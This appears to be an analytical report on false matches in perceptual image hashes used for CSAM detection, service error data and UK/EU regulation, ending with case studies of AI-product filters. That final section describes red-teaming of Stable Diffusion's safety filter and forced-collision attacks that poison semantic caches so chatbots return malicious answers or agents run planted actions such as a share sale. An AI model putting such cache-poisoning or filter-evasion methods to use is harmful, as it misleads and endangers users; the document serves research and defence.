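The first collision among unblurred faces came after about $2^{16}$ images, roughly four billion times sooner than the birthday bound suggests. Roboflow, a computer vision company, had found two natural collisions in NeuralHash in August 2021, although the paper describes its own as the first. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports a search through 1.43 million ImageNet pictures, in which a picture of a nail had the same hash as one of a ski, and a picture of a hatchet had the same hash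 as one of a nematode worm.

Roboflow put the ImageNet collision rate at 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but this counts every pair twice. There were about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs, so the rate was about 1 in 500 billion. CelebA, which has unblurred faces, contains 197,970 distinct images after removing the 4,629 known copies. These form 19.6 billion pairs, of which 12 collided, or about 1 in 1.6 billion. Two celebrity faces were therefore roughly 300 times as likely to collide as two ImageNet pictures.

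### Why 96 bits act like 31

This is partly because some bits of the hash are biased. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 30,000 images from each set and counted how often each bit was 1. In the photographs without people, every bit was 1 for between 35% and 65% of the images. In the unblurred faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and in the heavily blurred faces, 61 did.

A biased bit is less useful for telling images apart. If a bit is 1 in a share $p$ of images, two random images agree on it with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That is 50% for a fair bit and 68% for a bit that is 1 in 80% of images. Combining these probabilities for all 96 bits, the researchers calculated that bias alone would reduce the number of unblurred faces needed for a first collision from $2^{48}$ to about $2^{43.5}$. That is still 12 trillion images, so bias explains only a small part of the result.

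The larger problem is that the bits are not independent. Two independent, fair bits should agree in about half of images. For unblurred faces, 14% of bit pairs agreed in less than 40% or more than 60% of images, compared with 0.2% for photographs without people and 48% for heavily blurred faces. The bits are probably correlated because portraits have so much in common. If most pictures show a face in the middle of the frame, several bits may record much the same thing.

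The researchers summarised the combined effect as an effective hash length, the length of an ideal hash that would collide as often as the real one. It was 30.7 bits for unblurred faces and 26.0 for heavily blurred ones. The same calculation for Roboflow's two ImageNet collisions gives about 39 bits. The loss therefore also affects images other than faces, though less severely.

Apple updated NeuralHash on Macs around the end of 2023. The new version also produced 12 collisions among unblurred faces and none among photographs without people, but it did worse than the old one on every blurred set, with more than 1,000 collisions under heavy blur.

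### PhotoDNA at two thresholds

Microsoft has not disclosed PhotoDNA's matching threshold, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested Euclidean distances of 150 and 175, the range Steinebach had suggested as a good compromise between missed copies and false matches.

At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA produced one false match among the unblurred celebrity faces, between two images whose hashes were 144 apart, and missed 24% of the copies. At 175, it missed 18% of the copies but produced 32 false matches. The effective hash length was 34.2 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 bits at 175, out of a nominal 1,152.

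The paper contrasts these results with those of Steinebach, who found no false matches at distances below 200. His larger test compared each of 600 randomly chosen images with the rest of a collection of 160,000, about 96 million comparisons in all. The CelebA test made about 200 times as many. At the CelebA rates, Steinebach could have expected about 0.16 false matches at a threshold of 175 and 0.005 at 150, so finding none was the most likely outcome.

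The closest pair in Steinebach's test, at a distance of 50, was a colour photograph and a black-and-white version of it, which is a correct match. The next closest pair, at 221, seemed to come from a series taken within a short time. Steinebach also compared 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses with each other and again found no false matches up to a distance of 200, but that set contains only two million pairs. He called his experiments minimal compared with practical use and warned that services might need a stricter threshold.

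### What counts as a missed copy

The two studies' results differ more on missed copies. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA recognised about 98.7% of compressed or resized photographs at a threshold of 150 and 99.6% at 175. The corresponding rates in the CelebA test were 76% and 82%.

Steinebach made his copies himself, so each came from the same photograph as its original. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for pictures in CelebA that a person would consider the same or nearly the same. Their examples include identical images and images with different filters, but also one pair they label "very close pose". Two shots of someone in nearly the same pose are different photographs, and a service that looks for known files may not need to match them. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel do not say how many of the 4,629 copies were different photographs like these, so their miss rates may overstate how often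 true copies are missed.

This objection is a weaker defence of NeuralHash. PhotoDNA matched 3,800 of the CelebA copies at a threshold of 175, so those pictures were similar enough for an older, hand-built hash to match. NeuralHash matched only 1,559 copies in total, so it matched at most 41% of those that PhotoDNA did.

NeuralHash missed so many copies partly because the test counted only exact matches. Apple's 2021 design also required exact matches, although the researchers understood Apple's documents to allow near matches as well. Struppek and colleagues found that even moderate compression can cause a miss when hashes must match exactly. A looser rule would recover some copies but produce more false matches, and the CelebA test did not measure how many.

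Steinebach found PhotoDNA much less reliable on cropped photographs than on compressed ones. He concluded that a threshold loose enough to match substantially cropped copies would inevitably cause many false matches.

### The origin of "1 in 50 billion"

The figure of 1 in 50 billion dates back at least to 2008, when Microsoft, NCMEC and Hany Farid, who later helped develop PhotoDNA, made it a target in their requirements for any technology that would detect CSAM. Under these requirements, as quoted by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, the technology should wrongly classify an image as CSAM no more than once in 50 billion, and should correctly classify at least 99% of CSAM images. Read literally, the first requirement limits errors per image.

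By 2019 the target was being used to describe PhotoDNA's performance. In his testimony to the US Congress, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, Farid (2019) gave PhotoDNA an "expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion". He did not explain where the number came from or say whether it was per image or per comparison, but he contrasted it with a Facebook classifier that was wrong about one picture in ten, which again suggests a rate per image.

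Two years later, Farid used the number in a different sense in an interview with Fairbrother (2021) on *Safeguarding Podcast*. He agreed that the original requirements, including this one, had been "set up to fail", and said that any one of them would have been impossible to meet. But while explaining how the designers had tried to avoid confusing two images, he also said that PhotoDNA's hashes were distinct to about one in 50 billion, which sounds like a rate per comparison.

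The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace the estimate to Farid's testimony and know of no independent, rigorous evaluation that confirms it.

If someone tested the figure of 1 in 50 billion, it is more plausibly a rate per comparison than a rate per image. A tester would need about 150 billion images with no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 50 billion images cause a false match. A test of comparisons would need about 150 billion pairs, which 550,000 images can supply. The pairs would overlap, so they would provide somewhat weaker evidence than 150 billion separate trials, but the test would be feasible.

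### From comparisons to images

The CelebA results can be converted into rates per comparison, although the paper does not do this. At a threshold of 150, PhotoDNA produced one false match in 19.6 billion pairs, or about 1 in 20 billion. This is close to the official figure of 1 in 50 billion, if that figure refers to comparisons. Even at the official rate, a test of this size would produce at least one false match about a third of the time, so the single match is weak evidence against the official claim.

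At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA's error rate is about 1 in 610 million comparisons, some 80 times the official figure of 1 in 50 billion. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the official figure is correct for faces, it must apply at a threshold well below 175.

If the false match rate per comparison is $p$ and the list has $L$ entries, the chance that an image wrongly matches anything on the list is

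$$1-(1-p)^L \approx Lp$$

as long as the result is small and the comparisons are roughly independent. Farid told Fairbrother that the list used to test PhotoDNA had just 12 signatures and had since grown to 80,000. The table compares a list of that length with one of five million, about the size of NCMEC's.

| Hash and setting | Per comparison | Per image, 80,000 entries | Per image, 5 million entries |
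|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, official figure read as per comparison | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| PhotoDNA on faces, threshold 150 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 245,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| PhotoDNA on faces, threshold 175 | 1 in 610 million | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 120 |
| NeuralHash on unblurred faces, exact match | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 |

These figures are calculated from the paper's counts, not measured on any service. The last three rows probably overstate the risk for ordinary photographs, because they are calculated as if every upload resembled every listed image as closely as one celebrity portrait resembles another. But even the official rate in the first row, if it is per comparison, would produce 100 false matches in every million images checked against five million hashes. The same rate would have produced one false match in about four billion images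 checked against the 12 signatures in the early tests.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel use "false positive rate" in yet another way, for the share of images in a set that wrongly match at least one other image in the same set. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150, two of about 200,000 images were involved in a false match, a rate of 0.001%. They then extrapolate to larger sets:

| Hash and setting | 1 million images | 10 million images | 100 million images |
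|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.51% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16.1% |
| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 0.06% | 0.55% | 5.46% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 1.48% | 13.84% | 77.51% |

The rates rise with the size of the set because each image is compared with every other image in it. A matching service instead compares uploaded photographs with a separate list. If the number of uploads doubles and the list stays the same, the number of false matches doubles but the share of photographs affected does not change. The 16.1% in the table would apply to a service that checked faces against a list of 100 million other faces.

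The paper compares its rates of about one in a thousand to more than one in ten with the official target of 1 in 50 billion, and concludes that PhotoDNA misses the target by many orders of magnitude. That is true if the target is a rate per image. If it is a rate per comparison, most of the difference arises because each of the paper's percentages is based on millions of comparisons.

Meta's published error rate of 0.12% is not comparable with the paper's estimates, although the paper says they are consistent. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) shows that Meta divided its reversed decisions by the items it had acted on, not by all the images it had checked.

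### The two "one in one trillion" claims

Apple calculated, rather than measured, its "one in one trillion" limit on wrongly flagged accounts. Apple's FAQ, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote, gives the limit as a rate per year, but Apple's security review does not mention a year. The blog Educated Guesswork judged the calculation "fairly reasonable" as long as nobody deliberately creates false matches.

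Apple's figure applies to accounts, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe it as NeuralHash's claimed false positive rate, alongside PhotoDNA's 1 in 50 billion. Apple never claimed that the hash alone was so accurate, and its own test had found 3 false matches in 100 million photographs. The face collisions therefore do not directly disprove Apple's claim, but they strengthen the doubt about whether errors within one account are independent, since similar portraits collided far more often than varied photographs.

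Steinebach mentions a study in which NCMEC claimed that PhotoDNA had a false positive rate below 1 in 1 trillion and a miss rate below 2%. He had no details of how NCMEC reached these numbers but suspected that it combined measurements with mathematical assumptions.

NCMEC's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 1 trillion is hard to reconcile with the CelebA results, even if it is a rate per comparison. At that rate, the chance of any false match among 19.6 billion pairs would be about 2%. The single false match at a threshold of 150 could have been bad luck, but the 32 at 175 were too many to be chance. The claimed rate could still be right for a stricter threshold or for more varied pictures.

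### Celebrity portraits and real uploads

The CelebA images don't closely resemble either the images users upload to a service or those on a CSAM list. They are mostly frontal portraits with limited variety in their settings, and more than 70% show white people. Users also upload landscapes, screenshots and meals, and many of the abuse images on a CSAM list probably show much more than a face. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that their collection is narrow and call it a starting point, but they argue that it is still relevant because faces are common in CSAM.

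Apple's test suggests that the false-match rate can depend heavily on the choice of pictures. Apple compared its 100 million photographs with hashes of NCMEC's collection, but did not say how many hashes there were. If there were one million, the test made 100 trillion comparisons, which would have produced about 61,000 false matches at the rate for unblurred celebrity faces and about 200 at the ImageNet rate. Apple reported three false matches. It also tested about 500,000 images of adult pornography, which might be expected to resemble CSAM more closely, and found none.

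Apple has not published the pictures or the hashes, so outsiders cannot repeat this test. But unless the list was very short or the count was badly wrong, the rate for celebrity faces greatly overstates how often NeuralHash would match an ordinary photograph to a CSAM list. Roboflow suggested a possible reason: both of its colliding pairs showed objects on plain backgrounds, which it considered unlike the pictures on such a list.

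Some users may face a higher risk of false matches than the average over all photographs suggests. Someone whose library is mostly close-up portraits may have a rate closer to the CelebA rate than someone who photographs landscapes would. Apple's figures do not separate these two kinds of library, and the CelebA test does not measure how often a portrait would match an image of abuse.

Before publishing, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sent their findings to Apple and Microsoft. By their account, Apple reproduced all of the results, acknowledged the problems and said it was investigating solutions. They describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and say that the PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. The PhotoDNA copy they tested was leaked, but their account makes it unlikely that the collisions came from faulty or outdated software.

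The researchers also asked organisations with access to CSAM to help test the hashes on real material. None had agreed by the time the researchers submitted the paper, but they planned to keep trying. For PhotoDNA, the most useful test would compare a large sample of ordinary uploads with a real list at the threshold that services use, and would report the length of the list and the number of false matches.

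## Records from services that use hash matching

Online services compare ordinary uploads with real CSAM lists, a test that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could not arrange. The services publish only some of the results. The fullest figures come from reports required by a temporary EU law, Regulation 2021/1232, which let messaging and webmail companies scan for CSAM voluntarily and required them to report on it each year. In 2025 the European Commission compiled the reports for 2023 and 2024 from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers.

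The companies did not use the Commission's standard form, and they calculated their errors in different ways. These are the ratios for 2024:

| Company | Error ratio | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | 10 matches that reviewers did not confirm, out of 1,834 |
| Meta | 0.12% | about 1,800 items restored after appeals, out of 1.5 million acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0 account actions reversed, out of 0 appeals |
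| Microsoft | none | too little data, according to the company |
| Yubo | 13% | share of cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |

No company divided its errors by the number of images it had checked, so none of these figures is a false match rate per image. The figures also leave out every listed image that the software failed to recognise.

### Errors among matches

Google's ratio is the most informative because it covers only hash matching and includes matches that no user complained about. In 2023 it was 1.14% (18 of 1,576). Reviewers therefore confirmed about 99% of Google's matches in both years, though the numbers are small.

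Google also reinstated 19 of the 216 users who appealed a suspension in 2024, more than its ten unconfirmed matches. Reviewers may have missed some errors, or the suspensions may have had other causes. The companies gave the Commission little information about why they reversed decisions.

Meta's ratio was 0.12% in 2024 and 0.32% in 2023. It combines all of Meta's detection tools and counts an error only if the user appealed and Meta agreed, so it is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. In 2024, users appealed against Meta's decisions on about 76,900 items, roughly 5% of the total, and won 2.3% of those appeals. If the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, Meta would have acted wrongly on about 35,000 items rather than 1,800. The real number is probably lower than 35,000, since people who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

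Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives a similar-looking number for a different measure. Meta found that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This figure covers every policy, from nudity to spam, and the denominator is hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which Meta took no action on. If the total were 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrong removals. Meta also disclosed that a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

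### Matches among everything scanned

Only Microsoft and LinkedIn told the Commission how much content they had scanned. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified over 26,000 as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. The proportion was the same in 2023.

These volumes allow a rough check on the false match rates calculated from laboratory tests. If PhotoDNA's official rate of 1 in 50 billion applies to each comparison, a list of five million hashes would produce one false match per 10,000 images. Microsoft would then have had about 960,000 false matches in 2024, some 37 times the number of items it identified as CSAM. Microsoft did not disclose how many matches its reviewers rejected, so that total remains possible. But Google's reviewers rejected only about one match in 180. At that ratio, Microsoft would have had about 140 false matches, or one in 70 million items.

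That estimate applies one company's error ratio to another's traffic, so it could be wrong by a large factor. Still, it suggests that false matches are much rarer in practice than the tests on celebrity faces imply. The services may use stricter thresholds or shorter lists, or their users' uploads may be more varied than celebrity portraits.

LinkedIn scanned over 46 million images from the EU in 2023 and 2024 and identified three as CSAM. On a service with so little CSAM, even a very accurate hash can be wrong more often than right when it reports a match. If $g$ is the number of correct matches per image scanned and $f$ the number of false ones, the share of matches that are wrong is

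$$\frac{f}{f+g}$$

Suppose that the false-match rate $f$ is one in ten million items on both services. At Microsoft, with 2.7 correct matches per million items, about 4% of matches would be wrong. At LinkedIn, with 0.065 correct matches per million, about 60% would be wrong, even with the same software and threshold.

This may explain a figure that critics of scanning often repeat. According to My Privacy Blog's *Germany's 2024 report exposes Chat Control's fatal flaw*, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known CSAM, and manual review confirmed only 31 of the cases. The blog is a weak source, but its figure is close to what the arithmetic predicts for a service like LinkedIn. If accurate, the figure would not mean that LinkedIn's hash was worse than Google's.

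### Wrongly accused users

The 13% error ratio that Yubo gave the Commission is far higher than the other ratios because it covers only the detection of new CSAM and of the solicitation or exploitation of children. These are harder to detect than known CSAM, and a hash list cannot recognise them. Of the 7,720 EU accounts that Yubo suspended in 2023, two had shared known CSAM, and the rest had shared new material or had solicited or exploited a child.

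The best-known case of a wrongly accused user also involved a classifier. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account and reported him after he photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. He had just taken the photographs, so no list could have contained their hashes, and it was Google's classifier for new material that flagged them.

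Google's reviewer had no listed original to compare the photographs with, and made the same mistake as the software. The case is therefore evidence about classifiers and the people who check them, but only weak evidence about how often hashes collide.

Meta's reports to NCMEC also mix the two kinds of detection. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* counts over two million reports of child sexual exploitation from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in three months. More than 486,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult soliciting images from a minor, so dividing the number of reversed decisions by the total number of reports would not give an error rate for hash matching.

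### Searches of AI training data

In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links and captions that developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. As he explained in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), he selected entries that a classifier had scored as likely unsafe and submitted their links to PhotoDNA. He then used embeddings to find other images close to the matches.

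Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and child protection organisations confirmed many of them as CSAM. The search could easily have missed others because PhotoDNA could check only pictures that were still online. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 released a new version without 2,236 links that had matched lists supplied by child protection groups.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that a much larger search by Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected CSAM items in 2025 in data gathered to train its AI models. Amazon said it had removed them before training. It also said it had deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives, so the total cannot be read as a count of abuse images.

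Amazon deleted its matches and also reported them to NCMEC, so each false match creates work for the people who process reports. NCMEC's staff complained that Amazon's reports omitted where the material came from, which left investigators with little to act on.

### New images without a listed hash

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly average was 2.8 times as high. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a larger total for 2025 of 8,029, which includes videos.

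The count depends partly on where the charity's analysts look, and it does not measure how many images got past a hash check. But it shows how fast people are producing pictures that were not on any hash list when they were made. Such a picture passes a hash check without any attack. Once an analyst has found and hashed it, services can recognise copies, but its maker can generate another.

Some AI-generated images are altered versions of images already on a hash list, and may still match them if the changes are small. The European Commission describes offenders uploading known CSAM to an AI tool and adding new abusive elements. NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, but they also cover other uses, such as asking a chatbot for advice on grooming.

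### Evasion and forced collisions in practice

The Commission's tables have no entry for evasion or for deliberately forced matches. If one of Google's ten unconfirmed matches in 2024 had been a forced collision, it would look the same in the table as an accidental one. To estimate evasion, a company would have to check a sample of unmatched files by another method.

A fall in the number of matches is not evidence of evasion. Reports to NCMEC from chat, messaging and email services concerning the EU fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the overall decline in reports partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for CSAM. The number of CSAM items that Meta acted on in the EU fell by a similar proportion, from 3.6 million to 1.5 million. Encryption on this scale would hide any change in how often people evade hash matching.

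When Microsoft released a faster matching library for PhotoDNA in May 2023, it said that the new version was better at detecting flipped or rotated images. This implies that these simple edits sometimes defeated the old version. People flip and rotate pictures for many innocent reasons, so the edits were not necessarily attempts to evade detection.

The digital rights group EDRi (2024) argued that PhotoDNA users such as Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had shown how easy it was to force false positives. Developers published forced NeuralHash collisions within weeks of Apple's announcement in 2021. These were demonstrations, and Apple never launched the system that the NeuralHash collisions would have fooled. The company disclosures described here do not document a forced collision being used against a real user, or a laboratory evasion method being used on a live service. Because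 the companies report so little, this is weak evidence that neither has happened.

### Duties under UK law

Ofcom, the British regulator, is extending hash matching to more services. Its new rules will require pornography sites to use it to find CSAM, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). Other platforms will have to use it against terrorist material. Ministers laid the rules before Parliament on 16 November 2026. Parliament has 40 days to reject changes to Ofcom's codes, so the rules were not yet in force in early December.

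Figueiredo (2026) explains in *UK intimate image abuse rules sharpen expectations for platforms, search engines* that the codes recommend measures rather than strictly requiring them, and that a service can choose another approach if it can show that this meets the same legal duties. Ofcom (2026) took this position in September, when it gave platforms until the end of the month to have hash matching for intimate images in place or prove that their own systems curbed the images' spread.

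The government's announcement of the November rules gives no accuracy figure. For intimate images, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) states that a service should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of listed images that the software catches. The service should consider how many of its matches are false, review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of its reasons.

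The amendments set no minimum for either measure and do not call for services to test the hash against deliberate alteration. They rely more on human review. If nobody has verified that a hash came from an abusive image, a moderator should check the first match to that hash. After that, a service that is confident enough in its software may take down matching content automatically, as long as moderators review an appropriate proportion of it.

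Ofcom's separate power to issue a Technology Notice comes closer to a robustness standard. A notice orders a particular service to use accredited software against terrorist content or CSAM. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) sets out draft standards for that software, which explicitly cover adversarial attacks. The UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) followed in September. Ofcom still has to set up an accreditation process before it can use the power.

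In the May draft, assessors award 0, 1 or 5 points for the evidence a developer submits on each question. Software needs 80% of the available points for performance testing. Developers must report a false positive rate, but the draft sets no upper limit on it. Software needs only 40% of the points for dealing with threats, the objective that includes attacks.

Ofcom gives three sample questions for that objective, one of them a request for evidence from simulated attacks. If those questions were used, a developer could submit nothing about simulated attacks, score 5 and 1 on the other two questions, and reach exactly 40%. The software would still need 60% for robustness as a whole, which includes cybersecurity and reliability. Ofcom also rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), so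 accreditation will depend heavily on what developers report about their own products.

### EU law

Regulation 2021/1232 permitted scanning but did not require it. It exempted webmail and messaging companies from EU rules on the confidentiality of communications if they met certain conditions. Their technology had to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", and they had to provide human oversight and correct mistakes without delay. The conditions the European Commission cites do not include a numerical limit on errors or a test against attacks. The Commission concluded that there was too little data to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but saw no sign that it was not.

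Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report* called it reckless to make the exemption permanent on that basis, as EU governments were then trying to do. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, has long campaigned against scanning private messages. The exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The IWF has since said that it has lapsed and has campaigned for EU lawmakers to restore it.

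## Case studies of hashed lists and embedding filters in AI products

AI products match words, prompts and generated images in much the same way as photo services match uploads, and they fail in similar ways. GitHub Copilot's word list, Stable Diffusion's image filter and filters for copied training text are safeguards, meant to stop a model from accepting or producing certain content. Semantic caches use the same mechanism to save computing costs, and fingerprint look-up uses it to trace where a picture came from. Neither screens for harmful content, but researchers have measured their failures in far more detail than those of the safeguards.

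| Feature | What it matches | How it matches | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's word list | words in prompts and suggestions | exact hash | safeguard against offensive text |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | embedding of each generated image | closeness to stored concepts | safeguard against explicit images |
| Verbatim-text filters | runs of words in a model's output | exact text | safeguard for privacy and copyright |
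| Semantic caches | embedding of each prompt | closeness to earlier prompts | saving computation |
| Fingerprint look-up | hash or embedding of an image | closeness to registered images | tracing an image's origin |

### Copilot's hashed word list

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a list of hashes in the software and worked out which words they stood for. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list covered 1,170 words and was meant to stop Copilot from responding to offensive terms or producing them.

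Hashing kept the words out of plain view in software that anyone could download, but it could not keep them secret for long. A language has only hundreds of thousands of words, so anyone with the hash function can test them all. A hash hides a picture fairly well because nobody can try every possible picture.

The recovered list included ordinary political vocabulary as well as offensive terms, so hashing had also hidden choices that many users would have disputed. Unlike a list of CSAM hashes, this list could be audited once somebody recovered the words.

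### Stable Diffusion's undisclosed concepts

Stable Diffusion's developers released the image generator in 2022 for anyone to download and run, with a filter that checked each finished picture. The filter computed the picture's embedding with CLIP, a neural network trained to give pictures and matching captions similar embeddings. It blocked the picture if this embedding was too close to the embedding of any of 17 stored concepts. The developers published the embeddings of these concepts but not the words behind them.

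In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the concepts the filter checked for. They found that it was meant to block sexual content but did not cover violence or gore. Violent images therefore passed without disguise, much as an unlisted image passes a hash check.

The developers may have withheld the words to avoid publishing explicit terms or to make the filter harder to defeat. Secrecy offered little protection, because the filter ran on users' own computers, where they could test it as often as they liked. Secrecy also kept people who built products on the model from learning what the filter left out. Rando and colleagues argued that developers should document such filters openly.

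### Filters for copied training text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, which may be private or under copyright. GitHub (2021) studied this in an internal trial of Copilot with nearly 300 employees. It collected 453,780 Python suggestions over 396 user weeks (weeks in which someone used Copilot for Python) and searched them for sequences of words that also appeared in the training code, counting punctuation marks and brackets as words.

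The trial produced about 1,150 suggestions per user each week. Even if only one suggestion in a thousand copied training code, a typical user would see about one copied suggestion a week. GitHub later let users block suggestions that matched public code.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from reproducing verbatim any sufficiently long run of words from its training data. The model still produced slightly altered versions of memorised passages, sometimes in response to prompts that were not designed to evade the filter.

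In this case the secret was the training text, not the matching rule. The filter worked as designed, but exact matching was the wrong test for a leak because a slightly altered passage can reveal someone's private details just as well.

### Forced collisions in semantic caches

A company that runs a chatbot pays for computation every time its model answers a question. A semantic cache reduces this cost by storing answers and reusing them. If one user asks how to reset a router and another later asks the same thing in different words, the second user gets the stored answer. Amazon and Microsoft offer such caches to their cloud customers.

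The cache computes an embedding $f(p)$ of each prompt $p$ and reuses the answer to an earlier prompt $q$ if

$$\mathrm{sim}(f(p), f(q)) \ge \tau$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is usually cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A higher threshold $\tau$ is therefore stricter, whereas a higher distance threshold for image hashes is looser. A related design, the semantic KV cache, stores some of the model's intermediate calculations instead of its answers. It reduces each embedding to a short string of bits and requires the strings to be equal, much as NeuralHash does with pictures.

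Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, describe the embedding keys of a cache of model answers as fuzzy hashes and force collisions between them. The attacker takes a prompt that produces a harmful answer and adds text that brings its embedding close to that of an ordinary question. The model answers, and the cache stores the result. When another user asks the ordinary question, the cache returns the attacker's answer.

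This resembles the risk that someone doctors an image before it is added to a hash list. But a shared cache is much easier to contaminate, because every user adds entries by asking questions and nobody reviews those entries.

The researchers used 50 ordinary questions from a public collection and drew malicious prompts from 4,185 that they had generated. They attacked GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, at a similarity threshold of 0.8. They also attacked a semantic KV cache that they rebuilt from a published design, as well as the Amazon and Microsoft services. The ranges below cover two versions of the attack. One tested every candidate prompt on the target cache, while the other did most of its testing on the attacker's own computer.

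| Cache | Attacker's entry returned | Answer showed the malicious behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 83–87% | 77–81% |
| Semantic KV cache | 80–86% | 77–83% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 78–81% | not reported |
| Microsoft Azure | 87–88% | not reported |

The paper's headline hit rate of 86% is how often the more thorough version made the cache return the attacker's entry, averaged over the two caches in the first two rows. The answer showed the malicious behaviour less often, in about 82% of cases, probably because the model had refused some of the malicious prompts. Without the added text, none of the ordinary questions matched a malicious entry.

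The tests favoured the attacker in two ways. The victim asked exactly the question the attacker had targeted, whereas a real attacker would have to guess how people would phrase it. The main experiment also used a favourable pairing of embedding models. The attacker did not know the cache's embedding model and prepared prompts on a different, public one. In a separate test of 12 such pairings, this pairing had the highest hit rate, at 87%, while the average was 64% and the lowest was 50%. As with forced collisions between image hashes, attacks transferred best between similar models.

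Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on wrong matches. If a stored answer is right for a share $c$ of all prompts and the cache returns it for a share $h$, then

$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{match}] \ge 1 - \frac{c}{h}$$

For example, if an answer suits 1% of prompts but the cache returns it for 2%, at least half of its matches are wrong. The bound shows that an overly loose threshold causes errors. It does not imply any errors when $h$ is no larger than $c$, so it does not prove that every semantic cache is open to attack. The experiments are stronger evidence of that vulnerability.

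### When the cached answer is an action

A false match can have worse consequences in an AI agent, a system in which a model chooses and runs software tools. An agent's cache may store a tool command and its result, so a false match can replace the action the user wanted.

In a test built from a public set of tool-use tasks, the attack on GPTCache had a hit rate of 90.6%. The agent chose the right tool 8.7% of the time, down from 93.2%, and answered correctly 3.2% of the time, down from 87.0%. In a separate demonstration, the researchers planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. A simulated victim then asked about market news, and the agent placed the order.

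The model's safety training provides no protection when a match occurs, because the agent uses the stored result without running the model again.

### Secret strings and separate caches

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried adding a secret string (a salt) to every prompt before computing its embedding. A salt changes a cryptographic hash completely, but its effect on an embedding is much harder for a designer to predict, since similar prompts must still stay close together for the cache to work. The best version lowered the hit rate by 21 percentage points for GPTCache and 11 for the semantic KV cache, so most attacks still succeeded.

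Giving each user a separate cache prevents one user's entries from reaching another. But the company then loses the savings from sharing answers between users, which are the main reason to have the cache.

The team also suggested screening new entries by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Attack text often looks garbled, so it scores high. The team compared the scores of attack prompts and ordinary questions but did not give a detection rate.

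### Comparing the start of the answer

In August, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) responded in *LaCache* with a cache that also checks the answer. When a new prompt matches a stored one, a small model generates the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a fresh answer. The cache reuses the stored answer only if the embedding of its first 20 tokens also matches the embedding of the new tokens.

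The reasoning is that an attacker can write the malicious prompt freely but has less control over the answer. An answer that harms the victim will usually differ from the correct one, and usually early on.

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack with two language models and two embedding models. When a malicious prompt had produced the intended answer, an ordinary cache returned that answer to the victim in 79% to 95% of cases, while LaCache did so in 0% to 4%. LaCache also reused answers for 85% to 93% of harmless rephrased questions, compared with 95% to 100% for the ordinary cache. Perplexity screening did much worse against the attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, lowering its hit rate only from 80% to 65%.

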